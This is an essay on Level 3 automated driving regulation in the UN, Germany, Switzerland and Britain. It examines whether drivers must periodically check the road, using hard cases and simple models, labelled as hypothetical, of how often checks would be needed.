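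A few months before the vote, the draft was still vague about what counts as ready. It called for continuous assessment of whether the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association, supported the principle but told the US road safety agency that the draft defined neither term clearly enough to apply consistently. It took "awake" to mean not sleeping, and "correctly seated" to mean not reclined or too far from the controls. It added that cameras work less well in some lighting and with some eyewear, and that several states restrict the collection of biometric data.

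On that reading the sleeper and the reclined driver both fail, and the driver with a laptop passes.

The car must also detect whether the person is "suitably engaged" at handover. The adopted criteria are contact with the steering wheel and the direction of the person's gaze. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late amendment that changed the wording to a gaze at "the" area relevant to driving. This wording is odd because a driver is right to check the mirrors before taking over, and Regulation 157 counts this in the driver's favour.

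In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed fixing this and several other points, in documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Their proposals would let the user's gaze move between several relevant areas, and would replace steering-wheel contact with being physically in position to operate the controls. The user would also have to respond appropriately to the handover. If the user was not suitably engaged when the time ran out, the car would have to cancel the handover and stop safely. Another proposal would make the car give up control gradually as the user takes it, and take back some control if the car started to respond unsafely.

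These are sensible changes, though it is a little surprising that a regulation that took ten years to make needed them within four months. The same group would suspend films and other activities when the handover begins, but only those the car itself provides, so the rule would again not cover a laptop.

The looseness is partly deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the new rules rely more on makers' safety management, safety cases and reports from cars in service than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under this approach, one maker may accept a half-reclined seat and another may not, if each can defend the choice. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving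 Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation (FIA) calls instead for the fallback user's role to be transparent and the same across regulations. That would be better for a driver who rents a different car every month. At a January 2026 meeting of the working party that sent the drafts to the forum, China's representative said her country's national rules were based on the global draft with more detailed provisions added, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

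### The argument that readiness is enough

All these rules let the person stop watching the road. The case for this is that the car detects every situation it can't handle, warns early enough for a ready person to take over, and reaches safety by itself if the person ignores the warning. If all three claims are true, watching the road adds nothing beyond what the car's warning already provides.

Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise all situations in which it needs to hand back control, and its maker must declare the types of situation. This is stricter than Regulation 171, under which a Level 2 system can be approved even if it can't detect some of its limits. But for unplanned events, such as road construction or missing lane markings, Regulation 157 requires the car to issue the request "upon detection". The road crew's abandoned white lines aren't missing markings, so the car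 may detect nothing, in which case the rest of the procedure never starts.

The claim about early warning holds up better, at least for events the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver does nothing. At a constant speed *v* in metres per second, with ten seconds of waiting and then braking at 4 m/s², the minimum distance in metres is

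*d* = 10*v* + *v*² / 8

which gives about 200 metres at 60 km/h and 525 metres at 130 km/h. For unplanned events there's no such guarantee. If the car first makes out a line of cones 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, it reaches them in five and a half seconds. The ten seconds are the least time the car must wait before it starts to stop for lack of a response, and the driver may not have that long before reaching the problem. The car itself has to slow down for the cones or stop in front of them. Regulation 157 does require it to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, so the claim about warning time leans on the car's ability to cope without the driver.

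The claim about ignored warnings is that the car has this ability. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects to the whole category on the grounds that a Level 3 system that satisfies all three claims is in effect Level 4. If the car reaches safety whether or not the person responds, the car performs the fallback, as at Level 4, and the person is a passenger. If safety does depend on the person responding, the claim about ignored warnings is false, and somebody who has been reading for an hour is part of the safety system. Either way, the argument that readiness is enough doesn't describe a Level 3 car.

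The Chinese draft gives this some support, since its requirement to park out of the way brings Level 3 closer to Level 4, according to paultan.org.

One reply is that safety comes in degrees. A car that stops in a live lane with its hazard lights on has done something better than driving on, but worse than a competent person would do. A little algebra makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *r* be the number of takeover requests per hour and *m* the share that the person misses. Let *s* be the average harm from a stop the car makes by itself, and *h* the average harm from a handover to the person. Let *u* be the hourly rate of situations the car fails to detect, and *c* the average harm from each. The expected harm per hour from reaching the system's limits is then

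*r* [*m s* + (1 − *m*) *h*] + *u c*

In Koopman's Level 4 case, *s* is close to zero. A ready person then makes hardly any difference to safety, and could make things worse if *h* is larger than *s*, since asking somebody absorbed in a film to start steering at 130 km/h is itself risky. Defenders of Level 3 have to hold that *s* is too large for the car to stop every time, but small enough to accept when a few people miss the request.

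In a hypothetical example, 100,000 cars each drive themselves for half an hour a day and issue one takeover request every two hours of automated driving. If nobody in the driver's seat is ready to respond, the cars make 25,000 stops a day, many of them in traffic lanes. If drivers miss only one request in a hundred, the cars make 250. A regulator could reasonably allow these cars on the road with ready drivers and ban them without. The drivers' readiness prevents most of the stops, but it does not make the cars Level 4 in any useful sense.

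The reply weakens as the stops improve. A car that reliably reaches the hard shoulder has a lower *s*, so there's less reason to require the person to stay awake. The main remaining reasons would be severe faults, in which the car may not manage its normal manoeuvre, and the nuisance of cars parked along the motorway.

British law and the global regulation effectively accept much of Koopman's point but keep the category. The UK Act requires a car with a user-in-charge to pass the same self-driving test as a car without one, and to deal safely with a user who never responds. The global regulation requires both kinds of system to end in a mitigated risk condition. The Act and the regulation classify systems by whether they need a person available, which avoids the dispute over levels.

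Neither Koopman's objection nor the replies to it affect the last term, *u c*. Readiness lowers *m*, the share of requests that people miss. When the car fails to make a request, readiness helps only if the person notices the trouble.

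## Noticing a problem the system has not announced

If a driver only has to answer takeover requests, nobody has to do anything when the car fails to make one. German and Swiss law partly close this gap by also requiring the driver to take over when obvious circumstances show that the system should no longer be driving. This is the closest existing law comes to a duty of occasional checking, but neither country's rule specifies how often the driver must check or explicitly requires the driver to look at the road. Whether the rule still implies a duty to look depends on what is obvious to a person who is allowed to look away.

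### Section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act

The 2017 German rule (reproduced in the legal publisher Haufe's *§§ 1*) lets the driver turn away from the traffic and from controlling the vehicle while a highly or fully automated function is driving. But the driver must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, enough to be able to meet their duty to take over at any time.

The driver must take over *unverzüglich* when the system requests it, or when the driver recognises, "or must recognise because of obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold. The German government's 2021 review of the 2017 rules, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren*, explains *unverzüglich* as "without culpable hesitation". This definition sets no limit in seconds, and a driver who pauses briefly to assess the traffic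 before taking the wheel is presumably not hesitating culpably.

"As intended" refers to the maker's description of the system. If the maker has built a motorway pilot for dry roads, heavy rain is outside its intended use, even if the car is still driving well. A driver who has never read the description may notice the rain without knowing that it matters, so the rule depends on drivers having read the description.

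The rule treats actual knowledge and obvious signs differently. A driver who happens to glance up and sees that the car is following the wrong lines through a construction site has recognised the problem and must act, however subtle it was. A driver who was reading at that moment must act only if the problem was obvious. So the more watchful of the two has more legal duties, which is an odd incentive for a rule meant to catch what the car misses. (The watchful driver is also less likely to crash, which most people will find the better argument for looking up.)

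The permission and the duty also define each other. Under the Act, drivers must stay perceptive enough to fulfil the duty, but the duty depends on what is obvious, and things are obvious only to somebody paying a certain amount of attention. A driver deep in a novel is perceptive enough if the duty requires noticing nothing fainter than a bang or a jolt, but not if it requires noticing four kilometres of roadworks. Both readings are internally consistent, and the wording alone does not settle which is correct.

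The history of the provision points towards the lenient version. The Bundestag's transport committee, which added the permission to turn away during the 2017 debate, cited other drivers sounding their horns at the car and emergency braking for no apparent reason as examples of obvious circumstances. A person who is not looking at the road can notice both.

The rest of the Act also suggests that the obvious-circumstances rule does not require drivers to monitor. Section 1a requires the car to recognise when the driver has to steer and to announce this with enough time in reserve, and the maker must make a binding declaration that it can. The Bundesregierung describes these functions as ones the driver does not need to monitor. On paper, the obvious-circumstances rule should hardly ever apply, because the car will have made a request first. The rule is a backstop for cars that fall short of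 their own specification, and it would be strange if it brought back the monitoring that the rest of the law had abolished.

### Article 23 of the Swiss ordinance

Article 23 of the Swiss Federal Council's ordinance on automated driving, the *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), has been in force since 1 March 2025 and applies on motorways with separate carriageways. Once the system is on, drivers may let go of the wheel and do not have to monitor the vehicle and the traffic constantly. They must remain ready and able to drive again at any time, keep their field of view clear, and avoid anything that could delay them in taking over.

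The takeover duty has the same two triggers as in Germany, but the conditions are worded differently. Swiss drivers must take over when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer be used safely and in line with the traffic rules. This covers more than the conditions in the manufacturer's manual. A car that keeps ignoring a speed limit can meet this test even within its operational design domain. The consultation draft, as Meyer and Zurkinden quote it, also covered use that impaired the flow of traffic, which would have required drivers to take over from cars that were merely slow. The final text dropped this condition.

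The Swiss rules do more than the German section to ensure that drivers know the system's limits. Anyone who switches the system on must have taken note of the manual and know the conditions of use. A dealer or rental firm must explain the system and get the customer's signature. This makes it harder for a driver to argue later that they did not recognise heavy rain as a problem.

The transport department's official commentary, UVEK's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), answers the question that the German text leaves open. It says that a duty to take over without a request should be assumed only with restraint. A driver who has lawfully switched the system on should be able to trust it either to drive or to ask for help, because otherwise they would have to monitor it all the time, which the ordinance is supposed to spare them. Circumstances count as obvious only if a person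 can notice them while turned away from the road and traffic. UVEK gives two examples: abrupt, clearly perceptible braking or steering that does not fit with safe driving, and sudden heavy rain or snow.

So far this supports the driver who is reading a novel. But a page earlier, the same commentary explains what it means to be ready. The driver may not sleep, leave the seat, or let a passenger or an animal block the view. They also may not turn away from the traffic completely, and must keep an overview of the traffic and the surroundings.

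Maintaining an overview of traffic requires looking at it, so the commentary, though not the ordinance itself, implies something very like a duty to check periodically. It does not specify how often.

The purpose of keeping a rough overview of what is around the car is to help the driver take over faster when the system requests it. UVEK expects regular takeover requests that leave very little time, partly because today's sensors cannot make out the traffic several hundred metres ahead, and partly because the technical rules treat roadworks as unplanned events. Catching the system's mistakes is a side effect, but a driver who keeps an overview will sometimes see one, and must act once they have recognised it.

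UVEK would relax the restrictions only once takeover requests with less than ten seconds' notice are rare and cars can stop themselves safely, given the speed of other motorway traffic. It expects to revise the ordinance soon after it takes effect in any case.

### Reading, texting and films in Switzerland

The ordinance does not name any permitted or forbidden activities. The commentary considers it not yet possible for drivers to do things that involve picking up an object they would have to put down before taking the wheel. Lüthi (2025), in *Automatisiertes Fahren*, a set of legal answers from the Swiss accident-prevention body BFU, concludes that this rules out any activity in which drivers hold something in their hands, such as writing a text message, reading a newspaper, working on a laptop or eating with both hands. The same applies to reading a paper book.

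The rules on films are less clear. A film on the car's built-in screen needs no hands and need not block the view, so the ban on picking things up does not cover it, and neither the commentary nor Lüthi expressly rules it out. But Lüthi also concludes that the driver must keep an eye on the traffic. A driver may therefore probably watch a film while looking up at intervals, but not become absorbed in it for an hour. The same would apply to reading from a fixed screen. This is much stricter than Regulation 157, under which a film can run until the takeover request.

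The Swiss government consulted on its draft ordinance from October 2023 to February 2024. UVEK's *Vernehmlassung zur Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), which reports on the 86 replies, lists relieving drivers of their duties among the most contested points. It records 11 of the 26 cantons as agreeing with the proposed relief. Some supporters wanted information campaigns because the term "highly automated driving" would lead the public to expect more than the tightly restricted list of side activities allowed. The Social Democrats opposed all cars that hand control back to the driver, on safety grounds.

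The canton of Basel-Landschaft objected most sharply to the wording. In its reply, *Vernehmlassung betreffend Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), the cantonal government (Regierungsrat Basel-Landschaft) pointed out that the explanations ruled out texting but the draft article did not. The article required only that drivers stay ready to drive when asked, so they would be allowed to text or read a book. The canton wanted a clear answer on whether drivers had to pay attention to the driving. It said its traffic police could hardly enforce the rule as drafted, and that a driver caught texting would have to be given the benefit of the doubt.

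The final article is firmer because it bans activities that could delay the takeover, but the explanations became less firm. The consultation version, quoted by Meyer and Zurkinden, gave texting on a phone as its example of what was not yet possible. The final version replaces the phone with a general reference to objects that have to be put down. Lüthi notes that the government's earlier dispatch to parliament on the revised traffic act had named smartphone use as an example of a side activity, and remarks that the legislature is inconsistent too. Lüthi expects the courts to supply the examples.

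German law has no counterpart to the Swiss rule on picking things up. Section 1b allows a driver to turn away from the traffic to answer email on a laptop, as long as they remain ready to perceive. Under the official Swiss interpretation, the same driver would be breaking the rules if they crossed into Switzerland with the laptop still open.

### Does the driver have to look up?

The case for an implied duty to check goes like this:

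1. The driver must act on what they should have noticed.
2. Nobody can notice a problem without looking.
3. So the driver must look up at intervals.

The argument is attractive, and Meyer and Zurkinden come close to its middle step when they write that, as a matter of principle, only someone who is still attentive can recognise the need to intervene. But they conclude instead that the rule is unfair.

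A person reading a screen can notice some things without looking at the road. They can hear a horn, a siren or hail on the roof, and feel a hard brake, a swerve or a rough surface. They will notice that the car has stopped, and if it enters a dark tunnel or the headlights come on, they can see the cabin light change at the edge of their vision. But they have to look at the road to notice a problem that makes no noise and exerts no force, such as white lines that a road crew has abandoned.

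Drivers must act on what they should have noticed, but what they should have noticed depends on what they were allowed to be doing. If the law lets drivers look away, they cannot be at fault for missing something they could only have detected by looking, unless the permission had ended. UVEK's test follows this principle, since it is based on what a person who has turned away could notice.

The argument fails because it depends on a problem that is legally obvious but undetectable to anybody who never looks up, and UVEK's test excludes that combination by definition. The driver has to act on a burst tyre but can notice it without looking. Noticing the abandoned white lines did require looking, but the driver had no duty to notice them under UVEK's test.

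A supporter of the argument can reject the test because it comes from a commentary, which does not bind a Swiss court and has no force in Germany. The standard in the German Act is what the driver "must recognise", and the driver must be able to do so "at any time". Looking away also need not mean looking away without a break. People who read on a train look out of the window every so often, and a driver who has not looked up for twenty minutes in a moving car is arguably no longer ready to perceive anything. On this reading, something is obvious if a person who looks up now and then would notice it.

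Reading the Act to require drivers to look up from time to time is reasonable, and nothing in the Act excludes it, but it fits poorly with the rest of the section. Permission to turn away from the traffic and from control of the vehicle is of little use to a driver who must keep turning back. Lawmakers also tend to specify the interval when they require something at intervals. Regulation 157, for example, requires the car to check for signs of an available driver in the last 30 seconds. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that drivers must look up sometimes. A court could not use it to decide whether a driver who looked up every five minutes had complied.

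A more modest reading fits both texts. The signs that reach a distracted person often show only that something is happening, not that the system is failing. A reasonable person who hears a horn right beside them looks up to see why, and whether they have to take over depends on what they see. Under this reading, the driver has a duty to look when such an event occurs but does not have to check at regular intervals.

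German courts have rarely had to choose. In April 2021, the German federal government reported that no car with such a function was registered in the country and that it knew of no application for approval. The two manufacturers that have since won approval are already dropping their systems.

Lüthi's answers show how easily the standard can slip in the meantime. They first repeat UVEK's test accurately, but a few pages later they list cases in which the driver is criminally responsible, including failure to recognise a malfunction that the driver *could* have recognised. Almost any driver could have recognised almost any malfunction by watching the road, so this wording again requires constant supervision.

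### Hard cases

The table applies the rule to seven events, first under UVEK's test and then under the stricter reading, which also requires the driver to look up now and then. In all seven, the car makes no takeover request. The answers follow from the wording of the rules and are not court rulings.

| Event | What reaches a driver who is reading | Must they act, on UVEK's test? | Must they act, if they also have to look up? |
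|---|---|---|---|
| Burst tyre | Bang, jolt, pull to one side | Yes | Yes |
| Siren | Sound | Look up, and take over if the car does not make way | The same |
| Sudden heavy snow | Darker cabin, wipers, perhaps braking | Yes | Yes |
| Snow that thickens over half an hour | Very little | Probably not | Yes |
| Police officer's hand signal | Nothing | No | Only if they look up in those few seconds |
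| Long roadworks that the system misreads | Perhaps a rough surface | Probably not | Yes |
| Smooth drift towards the wrong lane | Nothing, until somebody sounds a horn | Not before the horn | Hardly ever in time |

A burst tyre is an easy case, and SAE International's standard also uses it as an example. Waiting for an alarm would be a mistake, because a violent pull to one side is the kind of movement UVEK has in mind. A driver who hears no alarm might still think the car has the burst under control, because the Swiss ordinance requires the system to detect every technical fault that impairs its driving.

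A siren does not mean that anything is wrong with the system. German law requires the car to be able to follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers, including making way for an ambulance. If the car pulls over correctly, the conditions for using the system still hold and the driver can go back to the email, but the driver has to look to find this out. A deaf driver will not hear the siren, and neither country's rule makes clear whether a circumstance can be obvious to one driver and not to another.

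UVEK's example covers precipitation that sets in *suddenly*, so snow that builds up slowly is a separate case. Such snow is quiet, and the light fades too gradually for a driver who is reading to notice. The system is supposed to notice instead, because the ordinance requires it to recognise the weather, the time of day, the brightness and the lane markings. If it fails, a driver who looked up even once during half an hour of worsening snow would see the conditions. Excusing the driver feels least acceptable in this case, and a court might well refuse to.

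Nobody seems to have solved the problem of how a police officer on the hard shoulder can signal a driver who is looking at a screen. A wave of the hand is silent and lasts only seconds, so the driver would miss it. Basel-Landschaft asked in its consultation reply how the police are meant to stop an automated vehicle from outside. In practice the officer would probably follow with a siren, which the driver must heed.

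With roadworks, a lot depends on whether the driver knows that the system cannot handle them. There are usually large signs well before a long construction site. A driver who sees one and remembers from the manual that roadworks are excluded has recognised that the conditions for using the system are about to end. They cannot go back to their film and claim that nothing was obvious. A driver who saw no sign, in a car that follows the old white lines smoothly, has no indication of a problem.

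A duty to look up from time to time does not help with a slow drift out of lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it slides sideways at 0.3 metres per second, too gently for most people to feel, it reaches the line in about three seconds. A driver who looked up once a minute would almost certainly miss it, and no court could fairly hold that the duty should have helped.

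The last two columns differ clearly only for the thickening snow and the long roadworks, which are both lasting conditions. A duty to look up would add little for sudden events, which are either noticeable without looking up or over before the driver next looks. How often a driver would have to look up to notice lasting conditions requires a separate calculation.

### Why Britain decided against it

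The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise the British government on law reform, considered a similar duty in the review that led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In their first consultation paper, in 2018, they asked whether a user-in-charge who was aware of a risk of serious injury should have to take reasonable steps to avert it.

It seems clearly wrong for the law to excuse someone who sits behind a working steering wheel, sees that the car is about to hit a cyclist, and does nothing. The proposed duty was also much narrower than the German one because it covered only risks that the person actually knew about, not those they ought to have known about. It could therefore never have implied a duty to look.

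There are still good reasons to hesitate before requiring people to act on problems they notice. A person who has been reading for an hour may misjudge the situation and swerve into a car that the system had detected and they had not. It is difficult to prove what someone knew in the last two seconds before a crash. A duty that depends on knowledge also gives people a reason to keep their eyes on the screen, as it does in Germany.

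By 2020 the commissions had shifted their focus from what the user should do to what the car should have to do. They proposed that a vehicle should count as self-driving only if it was safe even when the user responded to nothing except a clear and timely transition demand. The car would therefore have to detect and handle a burst tyre or a snowstorm, if necessary by issuing a transition demand. The commissions kept this approach in their final report in January 2022, and the Act's self-driving test follows it.

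The British rule is clearer than the German and Swiss rule, and easier for deaf users to follow because they need only perceive a signal designed for them. Its weakness is that when the car misses a problem, the user has no duty to respond, even though they are the only person present who might have heard the horns. The rule relies on regulators to keep such cars off the road, and it will be some time before anyone can tell whether this works.

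### A trap for drivers?

Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, worried about the obvious-circumstances rule from the start. It objected that the 2017 bill did not make clear what drivers were allowed to do while the system was driving, and that drivers might be blamed when it failed. Late in the process, the committee added the permission to turn away, which met part of this objection, but it did not define "ready to perceive" or "obvious".

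Meyer and Zurkinden make the fullest version of this criticism, writing about the Swiss draft, whose takeover duty is essentially the one now in force. They have the impression that the government wants to relieve drivers of the duty to pay attention and still hold them responsible for any accident that a fully attentive person could have prevented. Courts judge a crash knowing that something went wrong, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias). Meyer and Zurkinden therefore fear that judges will decide doubtful cases against the driver and treat the side activity as forbidden. Criminal law should only blame people who could have acted differently, and it is hard to see how a driver could have acted on a sign the law had allowed them to miss.

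Some of this has become less pressing. In December 2024, after Meyer and Zurkinden had finished their analysis, UVEK published its test of what a person who has turned away can notice. A court that follows this test has much less room to judge the driver in hindsight. But the same document keeps the demand that drivers have an overview of the traffic. A prosecutor could accept that the cones were not obvious to somebody looking away, and argue instead that the driver should not have looked away for so long.

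The German federal government says that whether a driver has met the conditions of section 1b must be judged case by case. It also maintains that the 2017 law created legal certainty by settling when drivers may turn away from the traffic without risking an accusation of negligence. These two claims are in tension. Case-by-case judgment is normal in negligence law, and it works for ordinary driving because courts have ruled for decades on matters such as following distances and worn tyres, and because every driver has a rough idea of what careful driving looks like, whereas hardly anybody knows what careful reading in a moving car looks like.

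The evidence in an individual case will also cover the car better than the driver. The Swiss ordinance requires a recorder that logs takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and safety-relevant faults. UVEK stresses that it collects no biometric data, so it will not show where the driver was looking. After a crash, a court can establish that the car braked violently twice in the minute before and made no takeover request, which is good evidence of an obvious circumstance. The court will mostly have to rely on the driver's own account of whether they had glanced at the road in the previous ten minutes.

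## What a periodic check would cover and how often it would be needed

A legislature could remove much of this uncertainty by writing the check into law. German and Swiss drivers have to infer how often to look up from words such as "obvious" and "ready", whereas an explicit duty could tell them what to look at and when. For a Level 3 car it might read like this:

> While the system is driving, the driver shall confirm, at least every *T* and whenever conditions noticeably change, that the system is on and shows no warning, that road, weather and speed are within the system's conditions of use, that the vehicle's behaviour fits the traffic, and that the driver could take over.

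The wording is hypothetical, and the hardest part to fill in is *T*.

### Five things to confirm

| The driver confirms that... | A glance can show | A glance cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| the system is on | The symbol or light for the current mode | Whether the system is doing its job properly |
| no warning shows | A minor message the driver missed while reading | A fault the car has not detected |
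| road, weather and speed fit the operational design domain | Snow, roadworks signs, a missing central barrier | Limits the driver has forgotten, a dirty sensor, an outdated map |
| the car's behaviour fits the traffic | Wandering in the lane, following too closely | An object the sensors missed, until the car should already be braking |
| they could take over | A laptop in the way, a seat too far back | Drowsiness, or how long they would need to understand the traffic |

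Checking that the Level 3 system is on takes a fraction of a second. Cars with such a system usually have Level 2 assistance as well, and a driver who switches that on by mistake may believe that the car is driving itself. The check can catch this mistake, but Regulation 171 already requires the car to warn the driver after five seconds of looking away, so the warning would usually come first.

Looking for warnings is even less useful, because the car signals the serious ones by sound or vibration and a silent failure produces no warning.

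A periodic check is useful mainly because the driver looks at the road and the weather. A driver who looks up will see thickening snow or a roadworks sign, either of which may put the car outside its domain without the car detecting it. As with the obvious-circumstances rule, this helps only drivers who know the system's limits.

Judging the car's behaviour takes longest and is the easiest to get wrong. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a lorry broken down in its lane and brakes gently, at 4 m/s², it starts braking about 163 metres away. Until then, it behaves exactly like a car that has not detected the lorry. Stopping at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, takes about 81 metres. The car travels from 163 to 81 metres from the lorry in a little over two seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice that it is not braking and react.

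A screen that shows what the sensors detect could help a great deal. In *Zusammenstellung geeigneter Sicherheitsindikatoren für die Bewertung der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion von Level 3 Systemen*, Yan, Pichen and colleagues drew up a 16-item checklist for Germany's federal road research institute, based on 38 studies and interviews with six experts. The checklist covers Level 3 systems up to 60 km/h. Its items include a permanent display of the traffic situation, such as a bird's-eye view, and a requirement that the system highlight relevant obstacles in a takeover.

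With such a display, the driver could notice the failure as soon as the lorry came into view, because the screen wouldn't show it. If that happened at 300 metres, the driver would have about six seconds instead of two. But the driver has to compare the screen with the road, because a driver who checks only the screen sees an empty lane and may be more confident than before.

Drivers can check some of their own readiness, such as whether a laptop is in the way, but drowsy drivers are poor at judging how drowsy they are. Regulation 157 already requires the car to check whether the driver is available, so this item is mainly a reminder for drivers to keep their hands free enough.

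Checking all five items might take three or four seconds. That figure is an assumption, but the check would clearly take much longer than the 200-millisecond minimum for a look under Regulation 171.

### A clock, a judgement, a change or a prompt

A rule could require drivers to look up every five minutes. Drivers and courts would understand it, and a car with an eye camera could record whether the driver complied. But people absorbed in a film are bad at noticing that five minutes have passed, so in practice the car would have to track the time. The rule would also require as many looks on an empty, dry motorway as in heavy traffic at dusk.

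Leaving the timing to the driver avoids this waste. International rules, reproduced in the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), leave it to ships' officers, who must check course, position and speed "at sufficiently frequent intervals" to keep the ship on its planned course. This suits a trained officer who is on the bridge to keep watch, but a driver who has not looked up for ten minutes has little basis for deciding that the next ten will be uneventful.

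People adjust their looking sensibly when they have useful cues. In *Visual sampling processes revisited*, participants watched six dials and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The chance that they looked at a dial depended on the angle and speed of its pointer, and they did not look at regular intervals. Similarly, a driver who has just seen dark clouds over the next valley would probably look up again sooner. But the participants had all the dials in front of them and nothing else to do.

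A rule can also require a check when conditions change. For example, SOLAS, the international safety convention for ships, requires that the crew be able to switch to manual steering immediately in dense traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous situations, according to shipinspection.eu's *What does SOLAS require regarding the use of steering gear at sea?* A qualified helmsperson must also be available without delay. For a car, the changes might include rain, a tunnel, a motorway junction or a new speed limit.

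A driver who is reading may miss a change in conditions unless the car announces it. An announced change is still a reason to check the road, because it can point to another change that the car has missed. For example, the car may detect rain and start the wipers without detecting that water now hides the lane markings. A driver who looks up when the wipers start has a fair chance of seeing this.

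The car can also prompt the driver to look. *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator study in which the car asked drivers to pay attention about 40 seconds before each takeover request. The car matched the warning to the driver's activity, such as a text message for someone playing a phone game or a vibrating seat for someone watching a film. The 19 drivers included in the analysis took over more safely with these warnings than with the same spoken warning for every activity.

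This is evidence about how to prompt people, but not about whether prompts reveal silent problems, because both versions prompted the driver and the car always had information about what was coming. A prompt on a timer can help with a problem the car has not detected, unlike a prompt that depends on the car detecting something.

A timer can still take account of the driver. In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) designed a controller that uses eye movements, heart rate and other signals to estimate whether a driver is attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. If the driver is not fully attentive, it can sound alerts or slow the car, and a timer lets it try something else if the driver does not respond. Slowing down is useful because it gives the driver more time before most problems become dangerous. However, the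 controller is designed to keep the driver attentive, and a driver can be wide awake and still not have looked at the road.

### How often is often enough?

A simple model gives an idea of the interval between checks. Its inputs are invented, so it does not estimate real crash risk.

Suppose the driver checks every *T* seconds, and a silent problem starts at a random moment between two checks. If nobody takes over, the time until the problem causes harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of τ seconds, so the chance that no harm has occurred after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/τ).

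The wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. Averaging e^(−*t*/τ) over those waits gives the chance that the check comes before the harm:

(τ/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/τ))

The driver then needs *r* seconds to take over. The chance of getting through those seconds without harm is e^(−*r*/τ), so the chance of catching the problem in time is

*P* = e^(−*r*/τ) × (τ/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/τ))

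The table gives the results when taking over needs five seconds.

| Time between checks | Distance at 130 km/h | Fast problem (τ = 5 s) | Medium problem (τ = 1 min) | Slow problem (τ = 10 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.4 km | 16% | 85% | 98% |
| 1 min | 2.2 km | 3% | 58% | 94% |
| 5 min | 11 km | 0.6% | 18% | 78% |
| 10 min | 22 km | 0.3% | 9% | 63% |

A driver who looks up every minute would nearly always notice in time if snow thickened over half an hour. A check every five minutes would still catch more than three-quarters of such slow problems. Checks hardly help when the car drifts towards the next lane, because that happens quickly. Long roadworks that the system misreads could fall anywhere in between, depending on how soon the old white lines lead the car into danger.

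To catch half of the fast problems, a driver would have to check the road about every eight seconds, even if they could take over instantly. If each check lasts three or four seconds, the driver is looking at the road nearly half the time. This is close to continuous supervision and would make it hard to enjoy a film.

A driver who needs five seconds to take over could catch at most 37% (e^(−1)) of the fast problems, however often they looked. A driver who is supervising continuously needs less time to react, and if they need 1.5 seconds, they catch 74% of the same problems. The advantage of continuous supervision therefore comes as much from being ready to steer as from looking more often.

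### Where the model flatters the driver

The formula assumes that every check reveals the problem. If each check instead has an independent 50% chance of revealing it, a driver who checks every minute still catches about 86% of slow problems, because there is usually time for a second and third check. For medium problems, the share caught falls from 58% to 36%.

Treating the checks as independent is also optimistic. A driver who does not know that roadworks are outside the system's domain will overlook them on the fifth check as on the first. If drivers do not recognise a third of slow problems at all, more frequent checks cannot raise the catch rate above two-thirds. Explaining the system's limits to the buyer, as Swiss law requires, may then help more than shortening the interval between checks.

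The model also assumes regular checks. A driver who looks up at random moments, with the same average interval, catches the problem before harm with probability τ/(τ + *T*), ignoring the time to take over. For medium problems and an average of one check a minute, this probability is 50%, compared with 63% for regular checks. Random checks do worse because some come close together and others are far apart, which is a reason to use a timer rather than rely on drivers to look up when they think of it.

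On the other hand, the exponential distribution lowers the share of medium problems caught, since it assumes some of them lead to harm almost immediately. If every medium problem took exactly 60 seconds to become harmful, a check each minute would catch 92% of them. But if every fast problem took exactly five seconds and taking over also took five, the driver would catch none, which is worse than under the exponential distribution.

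None of this gives an overall catch rate, which depends on the mix of fast and slow silent problems. If they were split evenly between the fast and slow types in the table, a check every minute would catch just under half. There is little data on the real mix because so few Level 3 cars are on the road.

### The price of looking up

Checking has a cost, or the answer would simply be to check all the time. Let *c* be the cost of one check, λ (lambda) the number of silent problems per hour of automated driving, and *d* the cost of each hour of delay in finding one. Checks then cost *c*/*T* per hour, now with *T* in hours. A problem waits half an interval on average for the next check, so delays cost λ*dT*/2 per hour. The total is smallest when these two costs are equal:

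*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*d*))

This holds when the time between checks is much shorter than the time a problem takes to cause harm. In that case, the earlier model puts the expected cost of each hour of delay at about *H*/τ, where *H* is the cost of a crash and τ is the average number of hours a problem takes to cause one.

In a made-up example, a check takes about two seconds of somebody's time, which costs one cent at €18 an hour. A crash costs €100,000, and a problem that gives no warning takes ten minutes on average to cause one, so delay in detecting it costs €600,000 an hour.

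- If a silent problem occurs once in 1,000 hours, the best interval is about 21 seconds.
- Once in 10,000 hours makes it about 66 seconds.
- Once in 100,000 hours makes it about three and a half minutes.

The required frequency of checks scales with the square root of the silent failure rate, so a system that fails silently a hundred times less often needs checks only ten times less often. This is somewhat discouraging for makers, who probably hope that a much better system would free the driver almost entirely from checking.

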